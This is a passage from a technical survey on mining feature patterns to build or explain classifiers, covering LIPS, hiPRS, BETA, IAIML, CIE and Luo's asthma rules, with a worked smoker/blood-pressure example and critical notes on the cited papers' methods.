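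Each item in Spooner and colleagues' patterns is a state that lasts for some time, such as poor balance in two successive rounds. A pattern combines states that occur together or follow one another. The algorithm extends a pattern only if the longer version meets the minimum support and its relative risk exceeds both a fixed threshold and the relative risk of the shorter version. These conditions keep the number of patterns manageable even when the minimum support is low. Spooner and colleagues found that relative-risk thresholds between 1.5 and 2 worked best. Below 1.5, the search returned too many patterns and took too long, and above 2 it often found none. With a threshold of 2 and a minimum support of 3%, only three patterns remained.

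Spooner and colleagues then used the patterns as columns in models that predict when a person will develop the disease. The best model, with a threshold of 1.5 and a minimum support of 1%, put 80% of pairs of people in the right order. In a smaller study of twins with only 26 diagnoses, the best figure was 68%. Both figures may be too high, because the mining step appears to have used everyone's diagnoses, including those of the people later used to test the models. Among the patterns the models selected, the highest relative risk was 5.07.

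The search cannot find protective patterns because it removes all normal test results at the start and never adds an item that lowers the risk. In the running example, it would extend smoking, which has a relative risk of 2.8, to {S, H}, which has 4.19. It would then reject {S, H, E} because its relative risk of 2.11 is lower than that of {S, H}, even though it is still above both thresholds.

All these relative risks come from recorded diagnoses, so the 5.07 describes how often participants developed Alzheimer's, not how any of the prediction models works.

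## Choosing a few patterns and weighting them in one model

A scored list of patterns is usually too long to read, and its top entries tend to repeat one another. *Hashing for Fast Pattern Set Selection* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to look for one good set of patterns instead of every pattern that is good by itself. Patterns are then chosen one at a time, and the value of each new pattern depends on those already in the set. Once the set is small, an analyst can fit one model that gives each pattern a weight.

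### Why the top patterns are near-copies

Adding an item to a pattern often removes only some of its records, so the score changes little. *Anytime Discovery of a Diverse Set of Patterns* (2016) makes the general point that similar patterns generally have similar scores. The running example shows the effect. With items for absence, such as $\bar{S}$ for "non-smoker" and $\bar{H}$ for "normal blood pressure", the three features form 26 patterns, and all of them reach a minimum support of 4%. These four have the odds ratios furthest from 1 in either direction, calculated from the classifier's probabilities:

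| Rank | Pattern | Records | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {S, H, $\bar{E}$} | 80 | 12.8 |
| 2 | {S, H} | 120 | 8.98 |
| 3 | {S, $\bar{E}$} | 170 | 4.39 |
| 4 | {H, $\bar{E}$} | 180 | 4.18 |

The first pattern describes the high-risk group, and the other three are the pairs it contains, so a reader who asks for four patterns gets four versions of the same combination. The pattern {S, H, E}, which shows what happens to smokers with high blood pressure who exercise, ranks only tenth.

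Patterns made of different items can also be near-copies. *What makes my queries slow?* (2021), which looks for patterns in slow database queries, gives the example of two conditions that concern different parts of a query but hold for almost the same queries. It measures such overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of records that contain both patterns divided by the number that contain at least one. This is 80/120, or 0.67, for {S, H} and {S, H, $\bar{E}$}, and 1 for high blood pressure and the tablets that exactly the same people take. One can then repeatedly take the best remaining pattern and drop all those too similar to it, which requires a similarity threshold. One can also group the patterns into clusters, which lets the user choose the number of patterns.

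### How LIPS chooses its patterns

Massi and colleagues built a rule for variety into their method, LIPS (Learning high-order Interactions via targeted Pattern Search), which works as follows:

1. Mine the rarer class for frequent patterns.
2. Count each pattern in both classes, and rank the patterns by the size of the log odds ratio, ignoring its sign.
3. Put the top pattern on a new list.
4. Find the patterns that are most dissimilar from those on the new list, and add the highest-ranked of these. Repeat until the list has $K$ patterns, a number that the user chooses.
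5. Fit a logistic regression with the $K$ patterns as its columns.

The dissimilarity of two patterns $A$ and $B$ depends on their items:

$$d(A,B) = \begin{cases} \max(|A|,|B|) & \text{if } A \text{ and } B \text{ contradict each other} \\ \max(|A|,|B|) - |A \cap B| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of items in $A$, and $|A \cap B|$ is the number of items the two patterns share. Two patterns contradict each other if they contain different values of the same feature, so no record can contain both.

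| Pair of patterns | Larger size | Shared items | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| {S, H, $\bar{E}$} and {S, H} | 3 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| {S, $\bar{E}$} and {H} | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| {S, H, $\bar{E}$} and {S, H, E} | 3 | does not matter, as they contradict each other | 3 |

The last pair differs in a single feature but gets the highest value, because the two patterns describe entirely different people. Both patterns are 1 away from {S, H} but 3 away from each other, which would be impossible with an ordinary distance. The measure also compares only items, so it treats high blood pressure and the tablets as completely different, although they cover the same 320 people. The Jaccard similarity would detect this overlap.

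In step 4, a candidate's dissimilarity from the list is its $d$ to the closest pattern on the list, and the rule should select the candidate with the largest value. The paper's formula has "argmin" here, which would select the smallest value and contradicts the paper's text. It would choose {S, H} straight after {S, H, $\bar{E}$}, the kind of repetition that the rule is meant to prevent.

The rule, applied as described to the 26 patterns, first chooses {S, H, $\bar{E}$}. The second choice is {$\bar{S}$}, with an odds ratio of 0.26, because it ranks highest among the patterns that contradict the first, all of which have a $d$ of 3. The third is {S, H, E}, which moves up from tenth place because it contradicts both earlier patterns.

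At the fourth choice, the two candidates with the largest $d$ describe smokers with normal blood pressure, one with exercise and one without, and both have an odds ratio of 1.01. The rule's weakness is that it can pick patterns with almost no association with the class, because it puts variety first and uses the score only to break ties. For small datasets, Massi and colleagues suggest a filter that would prevent this by discarding every pattern whose confidence interval for the odds ratio includes 1.

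A test of the value of variety compared LIPS with a version that simply takes the ten highest-ranked patterns. On simulated data, this version recognised only about 20% of the rarer class, compared with 85% for LIPS. Nearly everyone this version assigned to that class belonged there, but its ten patterns all described the same subgroup.

### Weights for risk and protection

The logistic regression in step 5 has the form

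$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_K x_K$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the record contains pattern $k$ and 0 otherwise. A positive weight $\beta_k$ marks a risk pattern and a negative weight a protective one. The comparison is between people who have pattern $k$ and people who do not, with all other patterns in the model held equal. The weight is therefore the logarithm of an odds ratio, but the comparison group depends on the rest of the model.

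This dependence can reverse a sign. The table shows four logistic regressions fitted to the predicted probabilities in the running example.

| Patterns in the model | Weight of {S, H, E} | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| {S, H, E} | +1.05 | none |
| {S, H, E}, {S, H} | −1.25 | {S, H}: +2.64 |
| {S, H, E}, {S, H, $\bar{E}$} | +1.38 | {S, H, $\bar{E}$}: +2.64 |
| {S, H, E}, {S, H, $\bar{E}$}, {$\bar{S}$} | +0.98 | {S, H, $\bar{E}$}: +2.23, {$\bar{S}$}: −0.53 |

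In the first model, the weight of {S, H, E} is the logarithm of 2.85, its odds ratio against everyone else in the earlier comparison of groups. In the second, it is the logarithm of 0.29, the odds ratio against smokers with high blood pressure who do not exercise. The comparison group changes because the second model also contains {S, H}, which accounts for the risk that all smokers with high blood pressure share. The second and third models make identical predictions for everyone, although {S, H, E} is protective in the second and a risk pattern in the third.

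The last row contains the first three patterns that LIPS would choose. Its variety rule avoids choosing nested patterns such as {S, H} and {S, H, E} together, but the protective effect of exercise appears as a negative weight only when both patterns are in the model. With the LIPS selection, a reader has to infer the effect from +0.98 being smaller than +2.23.

A variant called Scores LIPS selects risk patterns (odds ratio above 1) and protective patterns (odds ratio below 1) separately and counts how many of each a record contains. The regression uses only these two counts, each with its own weight. In the running example, the first two risk patterns would be {S, H, $\bar{E}$} and {S, H, E}. Every smoker with high blood pressure has exactly one of them, so the risk count is the same with or without exercise, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. Clusters LIPS avoids this by counting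 contradictory patterns in separate groups, each with its own weight.

### How well LIPS predicts

Massi and colleagues tested LIPS on the ten simulated datasets of 10,000 records mentioned earlier, using 70% of the records for training and the rest for testing. Each record describes the positions of two triangular tiles in two squares, using ten yes-or-no features such as "in the right half". A record belongs to the rarer class if at least one tile lies in certain areas, though some records are deliberately mislabelled. The researchers also used records of 286 breast-cancer patients, 85 of them in the smaller class, which they split into training and test sets in ten different ways.

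The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of the rarer class above a random member of the other class. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Lasso is a regression that shrinks weak weights to zero, and glinternet extends it to pairs of features.

| Model | Terms, simulated | AUC, simulated | Terms, breast cancer | AUC, breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without interactions | 20 | 0.49 | 51 | 0.65 |
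| Lasso without interactions | 10 | 0.49 | 10 | 0.70 |
| glinternet, best setting | 61 | 0.92 | 54 | 0.70 |
| LIPS | 10 | 0.92 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Scores LIPS | 2 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Clusters LIPS | 7 | 0.84 | 3 | 0.73 |

The simulated data were designed to require interactions, so the failure of the additive models is unsurprising. The comparison with glinternet is more informative, since LIPS matched its accuracy with a sixth of the terms. On the breast-cancer data, the AUC varied by about 0.04 to 0.06 between splits, more than any LIPS version's advantage over Lasso. Massi and colleagues conclude that interactions are neither very evident nor necessary in these data. The main benefit of LIPS on these data is a shorter model.

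### hiPRS and genetic risk scores

A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease. Standard scores give each variant its own weight and leave out interactions. *Learning high-order interactions for polygenic risk prediction* (Massi, Franco and colleagues, 2023) introduces hiPRS, which builds the score from patterns. Its features are single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions in the DNA where people differ. A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of the rarer variant at each position, so an item is a statement such as "SNP 4 = 0".

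Like LIPS, hiPRS mines the class of interest and fits a logistic regression to $K$ patterns, but it ranks them by mutual information:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b) \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is 1 if a record contains the pattern, $b$ is 1 if the outcome occurs, and the sum covers all four combinations. The result is zero if the pattern and the outcome are independent. Unlike the odds ratio, mutual information also depends on how many people a pattern covers. In the running example, {S, H} scores slightly higher (0.055) than {S, H, $\bar{E}$} (0.053), which has the higher odds ratio but covers 40 fewer people. "Smoker" and "non-smoker" get the same mutual information, so only the sign of the regression weight shows whether a pattern is associated with higher or lower risk.

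To keep the chosen patterns varied, hiPRS divides each candidate's mutual information by the average number of items it shares with the patterns already chosen, and picks the candidate with the highest ratio. It has no special rule for contradictory patterns, so {S, H, $\bar{E}$} and {S, H, E} count as similar because they share two items, whereas in LIPS they are as different as possible.

The ratio is undefined for candidates that share no items with the chosen patterns. If any such candidate exists, the published pseudocode takes the candidate with the highest mutual information overall, even if it nearly duplicates a chosen pattern. After {S, H}, it would choose {S, H, $\bar{E}$}. Limiting this step to candidates with no shared items would give {$\bar{S}$} instead and better fit the stated aim of reducing redundancy.

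In the main simulation, a person belonged to the positive class if their values for 15 SNPs met at least one of several rules, each involving three or four SNPs. Massi and colleagues ran 30 trials with 1,000 people for training and 500 for testing, and mislabelled 1% of outcomes. Additive scores reached an AUC of about 0.6. hiPRS with 40 patterns performed best overall, ahead of glinternet and a deep neural network, and still had an AUC of 0.8 with 250 people for training.

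In a ten-pattern model from one of the trials, hiPRS gave negative weights to both "SNP 4 = 0" and "SNP 5 = 0", which fits the rules in that trial. One group of rules required one copy of the rarer variant at both SNP 4 and SNP 5, and another rule required two copies at both, so a person with no copy at either position could not meet any of them.

A second simulation was closer to real genetics. Massi and colleagues drew samples with replacement from a study of 512 people, half of whom had the heart-rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, and used three genetic variants as features. The models with interactions did only slightly better than the additive score, and nearly all AUC values were below 0.7.

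Massi and colleagues also applied hiPRS to 349 German patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer treated with the chemotherapy drug oxaliplatin. Fifty of them died within three years, and the dataset left out patients who died later. Using nine SNPs, hiPRS reached an average AUC of 0.72 with five patterns, compared with 0.57 for an additive Lasso score with 28 parameters. The difference is large, but the evidence for it is limited. Each of the four test sets contained only about a dozen deaths, and they had no other group of patients to check the result on. They also seem to have chosen the minimum support and the number of patterns using the same four test sets, which would make 0.72 an overestimate. Only one of the five patterns, a combination of four SNPs, was in the model every time.

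Prostate-cancer research offers some further support. The review *From Cellular Radiosensitivity to Precision Radiotherapy* reports that a score built from risk and protective SNP patterns predicted late side effects of radiotherapy better than a classical summed score. The pattern-based score had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.78, depending on the side effect.

### Replacing outcomes with predictions

LIPS and hiPRS learn from recorded patient outcomes, such as whether a tumour returned or a patient died, and the resulting models explain only their own predictions, not those of a black box. To describe a black box with the same steps, one has to replace the outcomes with the black box's predictions when choosing the class to mine, computing the scores and fitting the regression. The fitted model is then a surrogate, and a positive weight means that the black box gives higher predictions to people with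 the pattern, other patterns being equal.

If the predictions are labels, this replacement can leave the regression with no best finite weight for a pattern. In the running example, {S, H, $\bar{E}$} separates the high-risk people perfectly from everyone else, so increasing that pattern's weight always improves the fit. Fitting the surrogate to probabilities avoids this here, as does penalizing large weights.

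The p-values that regression software prints next to the weights also lose their usual meaning. A p-value is normally the probability of getting a weight at least this far from zero if the pattern were unrelated to the outcome. The calculation assumes that outcomes involve chance, since two patients with the same record can fare differently, but most black boxes always return the same prediction for the same record. An analyst can also create as many new records as needed and query the model on them, and with enough queries even a negligible weight becomes statistically significant.

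Even with real outcomes, these p-values would be too small. Massi and colleagues argue that a short list of terms makes statistical inference more reliable, but LIPS chooses the terms because they look strong in the same data. *Selective Inference Approach for Statistically Sound Discriminative Pattern Discovery* (Suzumura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with two records, each containing one item, whose responses are −1.5 and 1.8. An algorithm selects the pattern with the highest total response, which is the item in the second record. If the responses were noise from a standard normal distribution, a value above 1.8 would have a probability of 0.036, which looks significant. But the algorithm would not have selected this pattern if its value had been negative, because the combination of both items appears in neither record and therefore scores zero. Ruling out the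 negative half of the distribution doubles the p-value to 0.072.

Suzumura and colleagues calculate such corrected p-values for mined patterns, and *An Efficient Post-Selection Inference on High-Order Interaction Models* (2015) calculates them for interaction terms in a regression. A simpler solution is to find the patterns in one half of the data and test them in the other. Both steps then have less statistical power, and a different split may produce different patterns.

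For a surrogate, fidelity matters more, meaning how well it reproduces the black box. Fidelity is best measured on records that were not used to fit the surrogate, and the result depends on the measure. The table compares three surrogates for the running example. Agreement is the share of the 1,000 people for whom the surrogate and the classifier give the same label, and $R^2$ measures how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier's probabilities.

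| Patterns in the surrogate | Agreement on labels | $R^2$ for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92% | 0 |
| {S, H} | 96% | 0.83 |
| {S, H}, {S, H, E} | 100% | 0.92 |

A surrogate without any patterns agrees with the classifier in 92% of cases, because it labels nobody high-risk and the classifier labels only 8% of people high-risk. An agreement rate is therefore informative only when compared with the share of the most common label. The third surrogate matches all of the classifier's labels, but it gives everyone without {S, H} a risk of 0.14, whereas the classifier gives some of them 0.1 and others 0.2.

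*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) presents BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations), a method that uses the black box's predictions from the start. BETA combines candidate patterns from an algorithm such as Apriori into two-level rules. The outer level selects a group of people, for example those over 50, and the inner level maps combinations of feature values within that group to the labels the black box assigns them.

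BETA scores whole sets of rules instead of ranking patterns one by one. A set scores higher if it disagrees with the black box less often, covers more people, and has fewer overlapping rules and fewer conditions. The user limits the number and length of the rules. Finding the best set is computationally infeasible in general, but the search algorithm guarantees at least about a fifth of the best possible score.

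Lakkaraju and colleagues used BETA to describe a five-layer neural network that predicted depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. With an average of ten conditions per rule, the rules agreed with the network for about 85% of people, while the other methods needed at least 20 conditions to reach the same rate. In a study with 33 participants, those who saw BETA's rules answered 94.5% of questions about the model's behaviour correctly. Those who used the two alternatives answered 89.2% and 83.7% correctly and took longer. These scores measure how well participants understood the rules, and even someone who understands them perfectly will be wrong about the network for the roughly 15% of people where the two disagree.

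### Using the pattern model itself

A pattern model that predicts outcomes as well as the black box could replace it, leaving no gap between explanation and model. Krishnamoorthy (2026) argues for this in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, using IAIML (Interaction Aware Interpretable Machine Learning), a logistic regression on patterns and single features with a cap on the number of terms.

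To avoid losing exclusive-or interactions, IAIML scores pairs of features before it discards any that look weak alone. The score is the pair's interaction information:

$$I(f_i, f_j; y) - I(f_i; y) - I(f_j; y)$$

This is the mutual information between the pair and the outcome $y$, minus the information each feature provides alone. In the exclusive-or example, each feature alone provides no information, but the pair provides one bit, which determines the outcome. The score is a screening tool and does not measure the interaction effect defined earlier. The additive example from the same table also scores about 0.01 bits, although its interaction effect is zero.

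IAIML has two versions. IAIML-R lets features from high-scoring pairs into the pattern search even if they look useless alone. IAIML-A instead adds terms to the regression, such as the product or difference of a pair's two features. By default, the user sets one limit that applies separately to patterns, original features and these pair terms.

Krishnamoorthy compared both versions with four other models on 24 real and 16 synthetic datasets. Two of them, XGBoost and LightGBM, are black boxes made of many decision trees. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is readable but large, with a lookup table for each feature and for selected pairs of features. RuleFit is a weighted list of rules taken from decision trees.

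| Model | Mean AUC | Mean number of components |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.919 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.917 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 0.917 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.912 | 131 |
| IAIML-R | 0.911 | 122 |
| IAIML-A | 0.905 | 120 |

IAIML came within 1.4 percentage points of the best model with 14 to 28 times fewer components than the three large models. What counts as a component varies by model, for example a tree leaf in XGBoost and a pattern in IAIML, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much a person would have to read. EBM's advantage over IAIML was statistically significant, while RuleFit and IAIML-A did not differ significantly.

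IAIML-A's mean AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.853 when Krishnamoorthy selected features by their individual information instead of choosing pairs by their joint information. On a synthetic dataset with two interacting pairs hidden among 100 features, IAIML-A reached an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.881 for XGBoost. Larger combinations remain a problem. IAIML's patterns contained at most two items in the main comparison, which would exclude {S, H, E}, and allowing three items lowered IAIML-R's mean AUC from 0.907 to 0.849.

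On some datasets, replacing the black box would make predictions noticeably worse, which the averages don't show. In predicting wine quality, the better IAIML version had an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.910 for LightGBM. On a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, IAIML-R had the higher AUC, 0.852 against 0.781. An organisation that is free to choose its model can compare the two on its own data before deciding whether it needs a black box. But a patient whose hospital already uses one can't choose the model, and a readable model trained on the same outcomes might reach the same prediction for different reasons.

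## Explaining one prediction with patterns mined over the whole dataset

A set of scored patterns describes how a classifier behaves across many records. The simplest way to explain a single prediction with it is to look up which of the patterns the person's record contains. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of mined patterns and $s(P)$ is the score of a pattern $P$, the explanation for a record $x$ is

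$$E(x) = \{(P, s(P)) : P \in \mathcal{P},\ P \subseteq x\}$$

Only the condition $P \subseteq x$ depends on the person. The patterns and their scores come from the whole dataset, so everyone whose record contains a pattern gets the same score for it. The explanation is therefore local only in which patterns it selects.

In the running example, smokers with high blood pressure have a predicted risk of 0.7 if they do not exercise and 0.4 if they do, and the average over the whole group is 0.6. Telling one of the 40 who exercise that {smoker, high blood pressure} goes with a risk of 0.6 is correct about the group but misleading about that person, unless the list also has a pattern that includes exercise.

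In return, mining happens only once, and each later explanation is a lookup that doesn't query the model again. LIME has to generate and score a new neighbourhood for every patient. The patterns also come from real records, whereas LIME's altered copies can have combinations of values that no patient has.

These methods differ mainly in whether they mine the labels the black box gives to records, patients' later outcomes, or the output of a local explanation method.

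### Confident itemsets

In Confident Itemsets Explanation (CIE), Moradi and Samwald mine the black box's labels for patterns with high confidence instead of high support. They argue that rarer values can mark a class's boundary accurately, while frequent values are often poor indicators of the class. In text, for example, words such as "what" and "the" are frequent in every class of question.

CIE works as follows:

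1. Run the black box on all records and group them by the label it gives.
2. For each class, compute the confidence of every item and keep those that reach a minimum, for example 0.7.
3. Join confident patterns that differ in one item. Keep the longer pattern if it reaches the minimum and all its parts do too.
4. Repeat until no new patterns appear or the patterns reach a maximum length.
5. To explain one record, collect the confident patterns that it contains and add up their confidences for each class. The class with the highest total is CIE's guess at the black box's label.

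(The printed formula for confidence is actually the formula for lift. The values in the paper never exceed 1, even for a word found in only one of 50 classes, so they appear to be ordinary confidences.)

In one example, a neural network classified the question "Where is Mile High Stadium?" as asking about a location. CIE's explanation lists "where" with a confidence of 0.888, "stadium" with 0.666 and the two together with 1.0, for a total of about 2.55. It also includes evidence against the prediction, listing "mile" with a confidence of 0.666 for a different class, questions about a count.

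CIE ranks patterns by support when it describes a whole class, but does not use support to explain a single record. A pattern found in half of a class's records is more useful for describing the class than one found in 1%. For the class description, an optimisation step then picks a small set of patterns that reproduces the black box's labels, covers many records and has little overlap.

Moradi and Samwald tested CIE on three tabular datasets and three text datasets. They explained a neural network, a support vector machine and a set of boosted decision trees on the tabular data, and a recurrent neural network on the text. They compared CIE with LIME and with MUSE, which builds if-then rules from frequent patterns. The table shows how often each method's explanation of a single record led to the same label as the black box, averaged over the classifiers.

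| Dataset | Task | CIE | LIME | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 0.904 | 0.847 | 0.874 |
| Compas | risk of reoffending | 0.901 | 0.820 | 0.866 |
| Thyroid Disease | sick or not | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.819 |
| TREC | type of question | 0.925 | 0.859 | 0.754 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | tone of a film review | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.722 |
| SMS Spam | spam or not | 0.910 | 0.832 | 0.731 |
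| Average | | 0.902 | 0.847 | 0.794 |

CIE came first on five of the six datasets. MUSE did worst on text, which fits the argument about frequent words, but Moradi and Samwald wrote the text version of MUSE themselves. A method that picks features at random scored about 0.5. For unbalanced data, a method that always predicts the most common label would be a more demanding comparison.

The abstract reports an improvement of 9.3% in fidelity and 8.8% in interpretability, but the paper does not show the calculation for either figure. In the table, CIE leads LIME by 5.5 percentage points and MUSE by 10.8. The average lead is 8.1 points, or about 10% in relative terms.

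The evidence on interpretability consists of the size of the explanations and a small user study. On the TREC questions, CIE needed 40 patterns to describe the classifier as a whole with a fidelity of 76%, compared with 70 feature weights for LIME and 80 rules for MUSE. In the study, 20 researchers and postgraduate students in artificial intelligence and related fields rated how easy the explanations were to understand on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.41 for CIE, 2.83 for LIME and 1.74 for MUSE. The participants did not have to predict what the classifier would do, so the ratings do not show whether they had understood it correctly.

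### What a search by confidence misses

CIE does badly on the running example. Only 80 of the 300 smokers have a high-risk label, so "smoker" has a confidence of 0.27 for that class. "High blood pressure" has 0.25 and "does not exercise" has 0.15. With a minimum confidence of 0.5, CIE discards all three items and never tries their combination, which has a confidence of 1.0.

As a result, CIE labels everyone "not high-risk". For a smoker with high blood pressure who does not exercise, it lists only reasons for the wrong label. One of them is smoking, because 73% of smokers are not high-risk. Lowering the minimum confidence to 0.15 lets the full combination in, but the label stays wrong because the confidences sum to 3.25 for "high-risk" and 3.75 for "not high-risk".

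CIE rejects the protective pattern {S, H, E} for a similar reason. The pattern has a confidence of 1.0 for "not high-risk", but its subset {S, H} has a confidence of only 0.33.

Unlike support, confidence can rise as a pattern grows, so CIE's requirement that all parts be confident saves time but also removes patterns that would have passed. In the exclusive-or model, every single item has a confidence of 0.5, so any higher threshold would discard the pairs that determine the output. CIE reports only combinations whose parts each point to the same class on their own, which is when a reader least needs the combination.

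### Rare patterns and chance

The objection to frequency still holds, because a minimum support of 10% excludes {S, H, $\bar{E}$}, the exact description of the high-risk group. But CIE has no minimum support, and an item that occurs in only one record always has a confidence of 1.0 for that record's class.

Many of CIE's patterns may be of this kind. Moradi and Samwald list 20 patterns for questions about substances, and 15 of them have the lowest support within the class, 0.029. The other values are 0.058 and 0.117, so the supports look like one, two and four questions out of 34. One of the rarest patterns is "ribavirin", the name of an antiviral drug, with a confidence of 1.0. If it occurs in one question, the network may have responded to the drug's name or to any other word in that question. (A few of the printed confidences, such as 0.87 for "organic", do not fit such small counts, so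 the exact numbers remain unclear.)

Suppose that a million patterns are unrelated to the classifier's labels, and that the classifier labels 8% of records "high-risk", as in the running example. If each pattern occurs in one record, about 80,000 of them will have a confidence of 1.0 for "high-risk" by chance. If each occurs in five records, only about three will. Requiring each pattern to occur in at least a few records therefore removes most chance findings and still keeps patterns far rarer than the usual thresholds allow.

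A test on new records would show how much CIE suffers from this, because patterns found by chance do not help predict new labels. But in the paper's formulas, the patterns come from the same dataset as the predictions they explain. If the experiments followed the formulas, a question's own rare words helped reproduce its label, which would make the fidelity figures too high.

The same question applies to a later version of the method for medical text. *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* (Moradi and Samwald, 2020) introduced BioCIE, which first translates each text into concepts from a medical vocabulary. "Nsclc" and "non-small cell lung cancer" then become the same item, so fewer patterns are rare merely because writers use different words. In tests with three datasets and three classifiers, BioCIE had an average fidelity of 0.915 for single predictions, compared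 with 0.832 for LIME and 0.767 for MUSE. The reported gain of 11.6% is the average of these two differences in percentage points.

BioCIE's results for one classifier give some evidence that it describes the model and not just the texts. The support vector machine classified 81% to 84% of the texts correctly, depending on the dataset. A method that always gave the true label would agree with the machine only that often. BioCIE agreed with it 91% to 92% of the time, so it must have reproduced some of the machine's errors. The results for BioBERT, a language model trained on medical text, don't provide this evidence, because BioCIE agreed with BioBERT about as often as BioBERT was correct. The evidence also depends on which texts the patterns were mined from. One dataset has about 550 articles on 26 hereditary diseases, and its test set is a tenth of that, or roughly two articles per disease.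 Patterns mined from so small a test set could reproduce the machine's errors just because they contain the words of the misclassified articles.

### Rules from patients' outcomes

Hospitals that use a risk model often want to know what they can do for a high-risk patient. *Automatically explaining machine learning prediction results* (Luo, 2016) proposes using two models, one to predict and another to explain. The first can be any classifier. The second is a list of rules of the form "patients with this pattern tend to have a bad outcome." Luo mines these rules from patients' recorded outcomes, not from the first model.

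In a test on predicting type 2 diabetes, Luo's method explained 87.4% of the correct predictions that a patient would receive the diagnosis within a year. A prediction counted as explained if the patient's record matched at least one rule. Luo points out that this is easier than predicting. A patient may match rules for both outcomes, and a classifier built from the rules would need a way to resolve that conflict. The conflict doesn't arise in the explanation method because it uses only rules for the bad outcome.

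A later test concerns asthma. Luo, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits*, explained a model that predicts which patients will need emergency or inpatient care for asthma in the following year. They used records from a hospital network in Utah and Idaho:

1. They took 315,308 records from 2005 to 2016, each describing one patient in one year. In 3.6% of these cases, or 11,332, the patient had a hospital visit for asthma in the following year.
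2. They mined these 11,332 records for patterns of up to five items that covered at least 0.2% of them.
3. They kept a pattern if at least half of all patients with it had a later visit. This gave 559,834 rules.
4. They dropped a longer rule if a shorter version had a confidence at most 15 percentage points lower, which left 132,816 rules.
5. A clinician marked which items could plausibly raise the risk of a visit. Removing rules with any other item left 124,506.
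6. The clinician also attached possible interventions to the items, such as helping a patient to find a primary care provider.

One of the resulting rules predicts that patients with at least 12 emergency visits and at least 21 different asthma medications in the past year will need hospital care again. The software shows a rule only if the prediction model has flagged the patient and the patient's record matches the rule.

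Chance is much less of a concern here than with CIE. To pass the 0.2% threshold, a pattern needs at least 23 records with a later visit, and at least half of the records with the pattern must have a later visit. If the pattern had nothing to do with hospital visits, the probability of this would be below one in $10^{20}$, negligible even for a search through billions of patterns. Several records may belong to the same patient, so the true probability is higher, but in this example even a very low threshold protects against chance. Luo and colleagues warn that setting the support threshold too low would produce many "overfitted rules".

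Luo and colleagues tested the method on 19,256 patients from 2017. The model flagged the 10% with the highest predicted risk, and 436 of these patients (22.65%) had a visit the next year. The rules explained the predictions for 391 of the 436, or 89.7%. This figure leaves out the other flagged patients, about 1,490 false alarms, and they do not report how many of these matched a rule. A care manager can't know in advance which patients are false alarms and would need explanations for every flagged patient.

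A typical patient also gets far too many explanations. Each of the 391 patients matched 974 rules on average, and one matched 9,223. Most of these rules are nearly the same, since each patient's rules contain only about 21 different items that the hospital could act on. Luo's original method therefore shows only a few rules and tries to choose ones that have no items in common.

### Do the rules explain the model or the illness?

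The asthma results suggest that the rules describe the illness. Of the 812 patients who had a hospital visit, 562 matched at least one rule. The model had flagged 391 of these 562 patients. The other 171 make up 45% of the 376 patients with a visit whom the model missed. For those 171, the software had a reason ready for a high-risk prediction that the model did not make.

The method's one link to the model is that rules may use only features the model uses. A rule therefore cannot include blood pressure if the model does not use it, but two models with the same features would get the same rules, even if a combination of those features affected only one model's predictions.

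Luo and colleagues describe a paradox in which two patients match the same rule, but the model correctly predicts a visit for only one of them. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to other items in the second patient's record that counteract the risk. This is reasonable, but the software cannot list those items because the clinician removes everything that does not raise the risk.

The running example shows how pruning adds to the problem. Suppose people fall ill as often as the predicted risks indicate. The rule for {S, H} has a confidence of 0.6, and the rule for {S, H, $\bar{E}$} has 0.7. The difference is less than 15 points, so the method drops the longer rule. A smoker with high blood pressure gets the same explanation whether or not they exercise, and exercise does not appear in any rule for them.

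A care manager wants to keep the patient out of hospital, so rules about the illness may well be more useful to them than rules about the model. Rules about the illness are less useful for checking whether the model is wrong. If the model flagged a patient because of a data error, such as a misplaced decimal point in a lab result, the software could still show a plausible rule about emergency visits and make the prediction look justified.

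Luo's group has kept using the same design. *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Predictions on Severe Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Exacerbations* applies it to another lung disease, again with rules from the training data. *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters* again states that the rules are separate from the predictive model.

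Mining the model's own predictions would answer the other question. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) look for rules that are consistent with all the predictions a model has made on past data. In the running example, "smokers with high blood pressure are high-risk" would not be consistent, because the classifier labels 40 of those 120 people not high-risk. Adding "who do not exercise" would make the rule consistent. For a smoker with high blood pressure who exercises, the shortest consistent rule would be "people who exercise are not high-risk", which holds for all 480 people who exercise and contains the item that lowers this person's risk.

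### Mining the output of a local explanation method

Even when the records are labelled with the model's own predictions, mining them also finds items that the model does not use but that occur together with ones it does. The tablets in the earlier example have the same confidence as high blood pressure, although the classifier does not use them. One way to avoid this is to run a local explanation method on each record first and mine only the items it marks as important.

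*Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) uses a method called CEGA to mine patterns across predictions. For each prediction, CEGA builds a transaction from the items that a local method such as SHAP or LIME ranks highest and the class they support. It then runs Apriori on the transactions.

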